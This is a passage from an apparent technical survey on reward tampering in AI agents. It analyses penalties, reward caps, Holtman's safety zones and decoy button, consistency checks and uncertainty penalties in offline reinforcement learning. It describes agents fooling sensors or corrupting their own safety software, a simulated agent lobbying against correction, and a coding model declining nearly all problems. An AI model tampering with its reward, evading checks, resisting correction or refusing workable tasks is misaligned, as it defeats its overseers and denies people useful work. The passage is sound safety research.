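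Real audits also flag some honest applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that more auditing helps only until there is enough to deter all faking. Beyond that point, extra audits only hurt honest people, who eventually stop applying. By the same reasoning, a penalty just above 106 would suit the robot better than one close to 200. Designers will know p and q only roughly, so they will want some margin on both sides.

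They also put a ceiling on the penalty. Applicants respond only to the detection rate multiplied by the penalty, so without a ceiling a lender could check almost nobody and impose arbitrarily large penalties on the few it caught. A planner who counts the harm of false accusations prefers more checking and milder penalties than a lender that bears none of that harm. Like the lender, an artificial agent's designers can raise the penalty without any immediate loss to themselves, by changing a number in the reward function. But they lose work later if the robot responds to false alarms by doing less.

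The upper limit also assumes that idling earns nothing. If the robot earned 5 for idling, honest work would earn more than idling only while 10 − 0.05L > 5, so the limit would drop from 200 to 100. Deterring tampering takes a penalty of 106, so no penalty could both deter tampering and keep honest work more rewarding than idling.

Even a small reward for inaction can lead a model to attempt almost nothing. In another of their runs, Agarwal and colleagues trained the coding model without an auditor. It received 1 for code that passed the tests, 0 for code that failed and 0.1 for declining the problem. By the end of training, it declined 97.5% of problems and solved 1.5%, and it declined all 400 problems in a separate set. Attempting a problem had a higher expected reward than declining whenever the model had a better than 10% chance of success, so training may have taught it to decline even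 problems that were worth trying. The run had no penalty for failure and no false alarms, either of which would have made declining still more attractive.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows p and q, but an agent that plans ahead uses its own estimates of them, which may be wrong. One that learns by trial and error responds to the penalties it has received, and it has received none for a trick it never tried in training. Even a perfect check in training would not ensure that the agent learns the intended aim. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee honest answers, even if every piece of feedback is correct. An agent that gives the answers an evaluator would accept earns the same reward in training as one that reports its beliefs. Likewise, if the check is always right in training, a robot that aims to keep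 the soil moist and one that aims to keep the check passing earn the same reward. They may behave differently once the robot finds a way to pass the check without keeping the soil moist.

### Paying only on a pass

The greenhouse check was originally a gate. Under a gate, honest work yields H(1 − q) and tampering yields G(1 − p). With the same numbers as before, honest work yields 9.5 and tampering yields 10, so the agent does slightly better by tampering. A slightly better check, with p = 0.91, would reduce the yield from tampering to 9, and the agent would do better by working honestly.

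Idling never beats honest work under a gate, however large the gain from tampering. A false alarm costs the robot one period's reward and never pushes it below zero. The price of this safety is that a caught tamperer also loses only one period's reward, so the check has to be good enough to cancel most of the gain by itself. Honest work wins only if

G / H < (1 − q) / (1 − p)

The size of the gain from tampering therefore matters a lot. In the greenhouse, tampering earned 1 an hour and honest work 0.7. A gate with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 needs to detect the cup only 34% of the time to deter the robot from using it.

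Designers can also combine the two, so that a robot that fails the check loses its reward for the period and pays L as well. With the numbers from the table, L then needs to be only about 0.6, because the gate has already removed nearly all the gain, and it can be anything up to 190 before the robot prefers to idle. The largest ratio G/H that the combination can handle is the product of the two separate limits:

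| Detection rate p (with q = 0.05) | Penalty alone | Gate alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 18 | 9.5 | 171 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry is the largest gain from tampering, as a multiple of the honest reward, that the arrangement can deter without making the robot idle. At p = 0.5, no penalty could deter tampering worth ten times honest work, but the combination does. In the bottom row, the check fails equally often with and without tampering, so no arrangement of rewards helps.

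### Capping what tampering can earn

Reducing G is often easier than improving the check. If the designers cap the reward at 20, tampering earns at most 20 instead of 100, while honest work still earns 10. The penalty then only has to exceed (20 − 10)/0.85, or about 12. A gate alone is also enough, since tampering earns 2 on average and honest work earns 9.5. The penalty would work with any detection rate above 0.1.

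A cap is essential when a sensor can report an arbitrarily large number. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a machine whose reward depends on a sensor's count of the paperclips it makes. If the machine could make the sensor report 10^10000, even a 1% chance of success would outweigh any ordinary penalty. With a cap of, for example, 5,000 per step, the total value of tampering has a known maximum, and designers can set a penalty large enough to outweigh it.

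The cap has to stay above what the robot can earn through honest work, or the robot has no incentive to improve. Someone has to raise the cap as the robot's methods get better. A cap alone still lets the robot collect the capped amount without working, so it is useful mainly because it makes a modest penalty enough to deter this.

### Holtman's breach penalty

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) combines a cap and a penalty in a design for a car factory run by a highly capable agent. The agent earns reward for the cars a production sensor counts. Encryption protects the data on the cable from the sensor to the agent's computer, so the agent would have to attack the equipment at one end to fake the count. An attack on the computer, which Holtman calls the compute core, is the greater danger because the core also holds the agent's safety software.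 The agent controls mobile robots and could drive one into the core.

The core therefore stands in its own building, some distance from the factory, with five metres of mostly empty space on every side. Sensors on the core's surface monitor this *safety zone*. If any new object enters it, they alert people and signal the core, where the reward function subtracts a penalty. Many learning agents occasionally try random actions, but this one must stop doing so during a breach. A similar zone surrounds the production sensor.

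The reward for cars has a cap, at twice the output that the designers expect over the next few months. The penalty for a breach is just large enough to cancel the most that the agent could ever earn under the cap, counting future rewards at a discount. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* writes a similar rule for the paperclip machine:

reward = min(M, count) − β · B · breach

M is the cap, and B is the greatest possible total of all future capped rewards. The term *breach* is 1 while something is in the zone and 0 otherwise. If β is greater than 1, the penalty for even a one-step breach exceeds the most the agent could gain by tampering. If the agent finds a plan with a 99% chance of evading the sensors and β = 200, the expected penalty is 1% of 200B, or 2B, which is twice the greatest possible gain.

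Holtman warns against making the penalty much larger, even though that looks safer. People, storms and wild animals can also breach the zone, even when the agent is idle, but guarding the core might prevent those breaches. With a much larger penalty, the agent could stop making cars and put all its resources into defending the core against natural disasters and possible attackers, and it might endanger people who never meant to attack.

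A calculation with the paperclip machine shows how quickly this can happen. Let M be 5,000 and let each step's reward count for 1% less than the one before, so that B is 500,000. Suppose the machine earns 2,500 a step from honest work, half the cap, and outsiders breach the zone once in 10,000 steps. With β = 2, each breach reduces the reward by 1 million, or an average of 100 a step, so the machine would give up at most 4% of its output to defend the core. With β = 200, the average loss is 10,000 a step. The machine would then gain by stopping production entirely if that prevented just over a quarter of the breaches.

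Holtman suggests adding a second safety zone as a decoy instead of raising the penalty. This zone surrounds a simple button inside the factory and uses the same type of sensors. Pressing the button without setting them off earns a high reward, and any press also shuts the agent down. An agent that discovers how to fool the sensors should go for the button first, exposing the flaw there rather than at the core.

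*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* specifies how large the rewards and penalties must be relative to each other. The reward for pressing the button must exceed the greatest possible gain from attacking the core. The penalty for a breach at the button must be larger than the button's reward but smaller than the penalty for a breach at the core. The agent also plans with a world model that deliberately differs from the real world, so that the agent has no motive to disable the shutdown before pressing the button.

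Suppose that honest work is worth 50 in total, a successful attack on the core is worth 100, and pressing the button is worth 200. The penalty is 300 for the button and 400 for the core. If the agent does not count the shutdown as a loss, pressing the button is worthwhile when its chance of fooling the sensors is above one third. Attacking the core gains it only 50 more than honest work, so the attack is worthwhile only when that chance is above seven eighths. An agent with an 80% chance of fooling the sensors expects to gain 140 by pressing the button and to lose 30 by attacking the core.

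The decoy works only for flaws that both zones share. A tunnel under the core building would not help the agent reach the button, so the decoy would not reveal it. The button also gives the agent a reason to look for flaws that would have been too unreliable to use against the core. This drawback seems acceptable only if the shutdown is dependable.

The zones still leave the agent other ways to cheat, such as staging a fake scene in front of the production sensor from a distance. Holtman expects people to find such loopholes over time and to correct the reward function through a separate terminal. An agent would normally have a reason to prevent a correction that lowered its reward, so the design adds a term that compensates it exactly for each change. In a small simulation, a factory agent without this term spent resources lobbying people to delay a switch from petrol to electric cars. With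 the term, it never lobbied at any of eight levels of lobbying power. The simulation did not include the safety zones.

The penalty also fails if the agent wrongly predicts that it will not set off the alarm. Holtman imagines an agent that paints one of its robots with pink polka dots and plans to send it into the core building to inject false production figures. The agent's predictor has never seen data from such a robot near the sensors, and it forecasts only a 0.027% chance per step that the robot will trigger the penalty. The plan looks profitable, so the agent carries it out. The sensors detect the robot as soon as it enters, but the predictor learns too slowly from the alarm. Seven steps later the core's software is corrupt, and soon afterwards the factory explodes and kills several people.

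A penalty of 200 times the greatest possible gain would not have prevented this tampering. The agent predicts a 0.027% chance of detection at each of seven steps, so it expects to lose 7 × 0.00027 × 200, or about 0.38 times that gain. If honest work already earns half the maximum, the agent expects tampering to add another 0.5, which is more than the expected loss. The sensors actually detect tampering close to 100% of the time, but the agent bases its decision on the rate it predicts.

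Holtman thinks this chain of errors is unlikely, because predicting that radar will detect a robot is easier than the predictions a self-driving car has to make. Simulations could estimate how often a given learning system makes such mistakes, and designers could use the results to choose the size of the safety zone. The risk of a misprediction unrelated to the core is harder to estimate. For example, an agent might speed up the production line without foreseeing that this will cause an explosion twenty minutes later. The breach penalty doesn't protect against such a misprediction, because nothing enters either zone.

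## Allowing only actions that keep beliefs consistent

To set a penalty or a gate, designers have to know how much each trick could earn and how often the check would catch it. A constraint needs neither figure, because it forbids the action outright, but it does need a way to recognise tampering without a list of every trick. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test that compares two of the agent's own beliefs: what reward it will see after an action, and what reward the resulting situation deserves. (*Wireheading* is another name for an agent's tampering with its own reward.)

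### Two beliefs about the same reward

The agent takes one action, a, which leads to a state s. The state includes the condition of the agent's sensors as well as everything outside them. A *principal*, the person or program that the agent works for, looks at the state and issues the reward u\*(s), where u\* is the true utility function. The agent does not know u\*, and it receives the reward through its sensors. Everitt and Hutter represent tampering as a function that turns the issued reward into the observed one, much as the delusion box alters observations. An intact sensor passes the reward on unchanged, while a sensor rigged to show 1 turns every reward into 1.

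The agent has two probability distributions:

- B concerns what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent then observes the reward r.
- C concerns what the principal wants. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. Adding up C(u) over every function that gives state s the value r yields C(r | s), the probability that the state deserves r.

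When the sensors are intact, the agent observes the reward that the state deserves. The designers must therefore build the agent so that B(r | s) = C(r | s) in all such states. An action is *consistency-preserving* if the same equation holds for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. The agent takes the most valuable action that meets this condition.

Tampering usually breaks the equation because it changes the reward the agent receives but not the reward the state deserves. If the greenhouse robot puts its probes in a cup, B makes a reward of 1 nearly certain, whatever the soil is like. C still depends on the soil, so it gives a low probability that a dry bed deserves a reward of 1. The designers only had to query the robot's neural network for the probabilities of rewards. They didn't have to anticipate the cup or search the network for its belief about where the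 probes are.

The design also avoids a weakness of Holtman's breach penalty. Holtman's factory agent correctly predicted its gain from false production figures but wrongly expected to avoid the alarm. In this design, the expected gain and the evidence against it both come from a single forecast, B. An agent that expects a fake reward therefore fails the check, and without that expectation it has no reason to arrange one.

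### Why shifting the evidence stops paying

The agent treats the reward as evidence about what the principal wants. After observing r in state s, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

Here C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives the state the value r, and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is its expected utility, judged by the beliefs that the agent will hold after seeing the reward:

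V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

The sum runs over all states, rewards and utility functions.

Without the constraint, this agent is no better than one that maximises reward. Once it has seen a reward r, it rules out every utility function that doesn't give the state the value r, so the expected utility is r. After a faked reward of 1, the agent therefore believes that the state is worth 1.

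With the constraint, the observed reward drops out of the formula:

1. Take an action that meets the condition, and a state s that it might lead to. The agent's average belief in u after the reward arrives is Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r), summed over rewards. By Bayes' rule, this equals Σ B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s).
2. Because the action meets the condition, B(r | s) and C(r | s) are equal and cancel. This leaves C(u) · Σ C(r | s, u).
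3. Each utility function gives the state exactly one value, so the remaining sum is 1, and the average belief is C(u), the same as before the action.

Putting this back into the value of the action gives

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The agent now ranks actions by the states they lead to, using its current beliefs about what the principal wants, so it gains nothing by arranging for evidence that favours an easier goal. It can still learn, because the reward it receives may change its beliefs a great deal. Only the average of its updated beliefs over the possible rewards is fixed in advance. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing some should. Tampering is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

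### Losing at chess on purpose

The worked example is a chess program with possible rewards of −1, 0 and 1. It can reach a neutral or a lost position, and it can also choose what its sensor does. The two candidates for the true utility function, u₁ and u₂, both give the neutral position 0, but u₁ gives the lost position −1 and u₂ gives it 1, as if the principal wanted the program to lose. The true function is u₁, and the program correctly assigns it the higher probability, with C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3.

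The unconstrained program deliberately loses and rigs its sensor to show 1. Only u₂ gives a lost position the value 1, so after seeing this reward the program is certain of u₂, under which losing is worth 1. Taking the neutral position and leaving the sensor alone is worth 0. The program has to lose because neither function gives the neutral position the value 1, so a faked 1 there would be inconsistent with both.

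The table applies the definition of a consistency-preserving action to six of the program's options:

| Position | Sensor | Rewards it expects to see (B) | Rewards the position may deserve (C) | Permitted? | Value without the constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Intact | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lost | Intact | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lost | Always shows 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No | 1 |
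| Lost | Reverses the sign | 1 (2/3) or −1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No | 1/3 |
| Neutral | Always shows 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lost | Always shows 0 | 0 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No | Undefined |

The constrained program can no longer fake a reward for losing. Losing without faking the reward is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral position, which is worth 0.

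Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions: intact, sign reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. It used seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent inferred C accurately from two states it knew were free of tampering. Under most settings, the constraint allowed it to choose only states with an intact sensor.

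This confirms the algebra but is a weak test of the method, because the agents could move directly to any state and forecast reward from a correct description of what each sensor condition did. A robot would have to learn from experience how to reach a state and what each sensor condition does.

### Tampering that passes

The table shows that a sensor stuck at 0 passes the check in the neutral position, where the program predicts 0 anyway. In the lost position it fails, because C gives a reward of 0 no probability. The sign reversal also fails there, since it would pass only if u₁ and u₂ were equally likely. Everitt and Hutter write that both delusions pass in both positions, which is a mistake by their own definition. The mistake does not affect the values of −1/3 and 0 for honest actions.

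However, the check compares probabilities, so it misses any tampering that leaves them unchanged. The proof above shows that the agent gains nothing from such tampering, but the tampering can still seriously harm the principal. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 stops the agent from learning. If u₁ and u₂ were equally likely, a reversed sensor would pass the check, and the agent would then learn the opposite of what the principal wants.

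Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, gives more alarming cases. Suppose an agent learns its values by asking people questions, and considers two answers equally likely. It could ask casually or emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people to give one of the two answers at random, or one that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. All these actions leave the agent's average future belief unchanged.

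Everitt and Hutter reply that tampering takes deliberate effort, so an agent with nothing to gain from it probably won't do it. They also expect the agent to prefer better information, and altering a signal can never make it more informative. But information is useful only to an agent with more decisions to make, and their proof covers a single decision.

### More than one decision

Applying the check at every step would prevent the agent from ever shifting the average of its future beliefs. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process with this property *unriggable* and show with another chess example that the property is not enough.

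A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals "white wins" and "black wins" but not the sides, so that its reward is 1 if the other side wins. Each goal has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The swap leaves the average belief unchanged, but it matches the agent's future goal to its future situation.

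Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property: a learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not control. This property rules out the swap, but it is much harder to guarantee than agreement between two forecasts, because the designers must know that the agent's evidence comes from such facts.

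### Where C comes from

The check can only be as good as C, and the designers cannot specify in advance how likely each reward is in every state. Everitt and Hutter suggest running the agent in a few situations where tampering is certainly absent, then calculating C from B. Each situation gives one equation per reward level, and the equations are solved for C(u). With seven reward levels and ten utility functions, at least two situations are necessary, and two well-chosen ones were sufficient in their experiment.

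In the chess example, a neutral position observed with a working sensor doesn't distinguish the two functions, because both give it 0. A lost position observed with a working sensor is enough by itself, because B gives −1 a probability of 2/3 there, so C(u₁) must be 2/3. But if the sensor were already stuck at 1 during this calibration, B would give a reward of 1 a probability of 1, the equations would give C(u₂) = 1, and the program would treat losing as its goal. It would then lose with a stuck sensor and pass the check.

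Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider an agent that observes rewards between 0 and 1 and knows nothing about how they may be false. For every possible world, they construct a second one in which each true reward R becomes 1 − R, but corruption leaves the observed rewards unchanged. Whatever the agent does for t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so a policy that does well in one must do badly in the other. The greenhouse robot likewise cannot tell from its readings alone whether the reward from the cup is false and the reward from watering true, or the other way round. The paper's positive results assume that some states are safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory.

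Even in safe states, calibration cannot rule out every wrong utility function. One candidate might be that the principal wants the sensor to show a high number. As long as the sensor is intact, this function gives every state the same value as the intended one, so tamper-free calibration cannot show how to divide the probability between them. If all of it went to the wrong function, putting the probes in a cup would pass the check and count as a success. Everitt and Hutter recognise the problem and consider using only utility functions that ignore the condition of the sensors. But then the designers have to know which part of the agent's internal description of the world represents its sensors, and the check was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Everitt and Hutter also suggest that functions that reward a high sensor reading may start with too little probability to matter.

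### Exact agreement and accidents

The condition requires B and C to be exactly equal in every state that an action might lead to, however improbable. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a mouse will chew through the cable from the greenhouse probes, leaving the reward at 0. B and C disagree in that state, so the constraint forbids any action that might lead to it. If this could happen whatever the robot does, no action is permitted, not even idling. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action always qualifies, and they leave open how well the result holds if B and C agree only approximately.

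In the chess example, suppose the designers let the two distributions differ by up to 0.1 in probability. The program could then lose with a sensor that turns 15% of −1s into 1s, which raises the probability of seeing a 1 from 0.33 to 0.43. The value of losing rises from −0.33 to −0.13, which is still below the neutral position's 0. If the tolerance is more than 1/6, the program does better by losing with a doctored sensor. A small tolerance is therefore safe only when the best honest option is worth much more than the one the agent could disguise.

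The proof also assumes that the sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. Everitt and Hutter call this assumption very natural, and it may be for a chess program, but sensors can fail without tampering, as the iced sensors on the two Airbuses did. If a greenhouse probe corrodes and the robot does not notice, it treats false rewards as accurate evidence and learns the wrong goal. If it does notice, B and C disagree wherever it goes, and again it has no permitted action. The constraint removes the agent's motive for tampering but does not protect against corrosion or a person who rewires the robot.

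### Utility defined on a learned model

Since the constrained agent ends up maximising Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), designers could make that the objective and drop the check. Everitt and Hutter considered this. If C never changes, the agent never learns what the principal wants. If C changes after each reward, the agent's future goal will differ from its current one, which gives it a reason to prevent the learning. Their own agent judges actions by the beliefs it will hold after learning, so it should not have this reason, although they have not proved this for a series of decisions.

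The difficulty disappears if the designers can specify the utility function themselves. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes an agent that first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the state of that model instead of from its observations. The designers describe what they care about, and the agent finds the part of its model that fits the description. In the greenhouse, they would describe the soil's moisture. Moving the probes to a cup does not make the modelled soil wetter, and it deprives the model of information.

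Hibbard gives two small examples in which this loss of information is enough to keep an agent from tampering with its observations. In one, the agent observes a switch that is randomly set to on or off every four steps and doesn't change in between. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value, and it can override its observation of the switch. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overrides its observations, it can only guess, and averages 0.5.

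Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples, not a general proof. The incentive comes entirely from the value of fresh information. If the environment were perfectly predictable, an agent that had learned it would neither gain nor lose by blinding itself, just as the agent was indifferent to tampering that passes the consistency check. The designers' description may also match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

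A bigger problem is that the model has to be right. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, and argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. Even a model that predicts accurately may not represent the task. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2019 work on reward tampering, point out that training a predictor to forecast observations encourages it to represent the task only if future observations will sometimes reveal how the task is going. If the greenhouse probes stay in the cup permanently, a predictor can forecast every reading perfectly without representing the soil.

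They add that the reward function has to interpret the model's internal states correctly, or the agent may seek out states that the reward function misinterprets. Further training can accidentally cause such misinterpretations. One version of a predictor might represent 90% confidence that the bed is moist as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the original version would then reward the robot for letting the bed dry out.

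### Planning with the current reward function

The greenhouse robot may be able to edit the code that computes its reward. *Current-reward-function optimisation* removes the motive for doing so. When the agent compares plans, it predicts where each one leads and scores the result with the reward function it has now. Rewriting that function would change future scores but not the plan's own score, so the agent gains nothing by doing it. The agent's action also cannot affect the function used for scoring, because that function existed before the agent chose the action.

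Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested this in a grid world where an agent is supposed to collect diamonds. There are more rocks than diamonds, and the agent can push a word to change the rules so that rocks earn reward instead. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent soon learned to do this and collected more reward. The agent that used its current reward function didn't push the word and collected diamonds much better. This agent needs access to the reward function itself so that it can check how much reward a predicted situation would earn, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning supplies only the rewards for what has actually happened.

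Designers also have to decide how the agent accounts for changes that people make to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe a world in which the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and a user corrects it to favour diamonds if the agent passes by. An agent that accounts for its future behaviour avoids the user, because it would stop collecting the rocks it now values once corrected. An agent that plans as if its present goal will last neither avoids the user nor edits the reward function, and it collects diamonds after the correction. However, it also does not protect its reward function from accidental changes.

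Neither version prevents tampering with the inputs to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and illustrate it with an agent that can stick pictures of diamonds over parts of its camera lens. If its current reward function counts the diamonds in view, it will count the pictures as diamonds. Similarly, the greenhouse robot would have no reason to rewrite the code that averages its two probes, but that code would still give the cup a 1. Everitt and colleagues propose combining the current reward function with Hibbard's approach, so that the function scores what the agent believes about the world instead of what the camera shows. This works only if the beliefs are accurate and the reward function can read them.

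Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested the underlying idea in practice in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their agent learns a model of reward from initial data that contain no cheating. When a new experience brings a reward that differs from the model's prediction, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores the resulting behaviour with its current estimates of reward and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, this agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to cheat.

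Much of the agent's success depended on the initial data. Without any, it cheated like the others. When Opryshko and colleagues instead froze the reward model after the initial training and dropped the comparison, the agent still matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The comparison mattered where the frozen model contained errors. In one grid world, the agent cheated without it, and its true performance fell sharply.

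In Tomato Watering, one of the grid worlds, an agent can make every plant look watered. The method worked there only because Opryshko and colleagues scored the simulated behaviour with a world model that tracked which plants really had water. If the model had come from the agent's own misleading observations, it would have shown every plant as watered, and the behaviour would have scored well under the current reward estimates.

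## Penalising uncertainty in the agent's own predictor

An agent that plans with a learned model searches for the plan with the highest forecast reward. A forecast can be high because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it, so the agent tends to find the model's mistakes. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2020) discusses this problem for industrial machines such as turbines, where a policy (a rule for choosing actions) may do very well in the model's forecasts and very badly on the real machine.

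A common remedy is to reduce the reward wherever the model seems unreliable:

r′ = r − λu

Here r is the forecast reward, u is an estimate of how uncertain the model is about this action in this situation, and λ sets how heavily uncertainty is penalised. The penalty builds a self-integrity check on the predictor into the objective. It increases with uncertainty, so the check is graded rather than pass/fail.

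Suppose the greenhouse robot has five predictors, all trained on a summer's records of ordinary watering. Their average forecast for another hour of ordinary watering is a reward of 0.7, with u = 0.02. Their average forecast for running the hose at full pressure all night, which nobody has tried, is 1.0, with u = 0.3. If λ is 1, the hose scores 0.70 and ordinary watering 0.68, so the robot runs the hose. If λ is 2, the hose scores 0.40 and ordinary watering 0.66, so the robot waters as usual.

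### MOPO

The method comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out during training. Nothing that happens in training can therefore correct a mistaken model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train an agent for this setting as follows:

1. Train seven neural networks on the records. Given a situation and an action, each network outputs a normal distribution for the next situation and reward. Keep the five that best predict 1,000 steps held back from training.
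2. Start from a recorded situation and let the current policy choose an action. Pick one of the five networks at random and draw the next situation and reward from its forecast.
3. Subtract λu from the reward, where u is the largest standard deviation that any of the five networks gives.
4. Continue for a few steps, usually one or five, and store the results. Improve the policy using a mixture of 5% recorded and 95% imagined steps.
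5. Return to step 2 with the improved policy.

Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for an ideal version. It assumes that u is never smaller than the model's true error, meaning the distance between the forecast distribution of next situations and the real one. It also needs λ to be large enough to convert an error in the forecast into the most reward that the error could cost. The penalised model then never overstates what a policy will really earn. If π̂ is the policy that maximises the penalised reward, then for every other policy π,

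η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π)

where η is the true total reward, with later rewards discounted, and ε(π) is the discounted total of u that π runs up in the model. The proof has three steps. The true reward of π̂ is at least its penalised reward. That is at least the penalised reward of π, because π̂ maximises it. And the penalised reward of π is at most 2λε(π) below its true reward, with one λε(π) for the penalty and another for the model's possible error.

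The model should be accurate along the usual paths of the policy that produced the records, so ε is small there and the agent should do about as well as that policy or better.

The λ in the theorem can be very large. If rewards go up to 1 and each step counts for 1% less than the one before, λ is 99 in the most general version of the argument, so an uncertainty of only 0.01 cancels nearly all of the largest reward a step can give. In practice, Yu and colleagues leave λ for the user to choose. They used values from 0.5 to 5 on the standard benchmark, where u is on a different scale. They acknowledge that their practical u, the spread that the networks output, is not guaranteed to cover the true error.

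They used simulated robots to test how much the choice of u matters. In the first two tasks below, the records come from an agent learning the same task. In the last two, the records come from robots learning to run forwards, and the new task is to jump or to run at an angle. The numbers are average scores, with standard deviations across runs.

| Task | No penalty | Disagreement among networks | MOPO's penalty | True model error |
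| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah, running | 6,409 ± 429 | 6,449 ± 115 | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,984 ± 148 |
| Walker, walking | 1,421 ± 359 | 1,924 ± 752 | 1,916 ± 611 | Not available |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | −981 ± 5,625 | 3,577 ± 461 | 4,017 ± 144 | 3,819 ± 136 |
| Ant, running at 30° | 19 ± 49 | 2,256 ± 288 | 2,531 ± 137 | Not available |

The penalty matters most when the task takes the agent into unfamiliar situations. For the running half-cheetah, it didn't change the average result but made the runs more consistent. Without the penalty, the ant failed at its new task, and the jumping half-cheetah's results varied greatly. The last column shows results using the real error, which only a simulator can supply. Using the real error gave somewhat better results in one task and slightly worse results in the other, so a better estimate of u would have helped little in these tests.

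But the penalty can't make up for information missing from the records. When Yu and colleagues turned the ant's target direction further from straight ahead, its score fell from 2,571 at 45° to 841 at 60° and −503 at 90°.

### Stopping where the predictors disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses disagreement between networks to end the imagined trajectory. It trains four networks and takes the largest distance between any two of their forecasts. If that distance exceeds a threshold, it classes the situation and action as unknown and moves the trajectory to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent receives a large negative reward for ever. This acts almost like a constraint, because the trajectory ends on reaching an unknown region, whereas a policy trained with MOPO may cross an uncertain region and come back if the reward beyond it outweighs the penalty.

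The guarantee again depends on a condition that nobody can check from the records alone. The model's error must be at most some small α wherever the detector outputs "known". The pessimistic model can then overstate a policy's true value by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward and γ the discount factor, plus a term for errors about where trajectories start. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the first term is 19.8, so even this small model error allows an overstatement of about a fifth of the largest possible total, which is 100.

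The model may also undervalue a good policy that soon reaches unknown states. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can avoid most of the resulting loss.

The experiments show this exploitation. Planning in the learned model without any safeguard worked well at first, but after a few hundred rounds of improvement, performance often fell quickly in three of the four simulated robots. With HALT, learning was steady, and the value in the pessimistic model never rose far above the real value.

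On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 across twelve standard datasets and MOPO averaged 36.6. MOReL scored higher on all eight hopper and walker datasets, and MOPO scored higher on all four half-cheetah datasets. The two methods also use different learning algorithms, so these scores don't establish whether stopping is better than subtracting a penalty.

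### What a planner can't change

One advantage of this check over one that compares physical probes is that the networks, the records and the formula for u all stay fixed while the agent plans, so an imagined action changes only the imagined situation. Putting real probes in a cup gradually corrupts a predictor that keeps learning from them, but imagining it doesn't change the predictor. If the records contain no cup, the penalty will probably also discourage the plan, along with everything else that is unfamiliar.

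That protection is a side effect that depends on clean records, and it may disappear if the predictors keep training after the robot starts work.

Even with clean records, a planner can still search for plans whose prediction errors the check misses. Suppose three predictors forecast rewards of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 for a plan that will earn 0. The average forecast is 5, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A second plan, which will earn 3, gets forecasts of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the score is the average minus λ times the standard deviation, and λ is 1, the first plan scores 4.92 and the second 2.84.

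A larger λ doesn't help, because the honest plan has the larger spread. Lowering the bad plan's score to its true value of 0 would require a λ of about 61, and the honest plan would then score about −7. MOReL's rule with a threshold of 0.5 would class both plans as known. Neither guarantee applies here, because u would have to be at least 5 to cover the error.

A planner compares thousands of plans and keeps those with a high average forecast and a low spread. When all the predictors overestimate a plan by a similarly large amount, the plan meets both criteria, so the planner favours such plans even if they are rare among plans picked at random.

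### Reward models that make the same mistake

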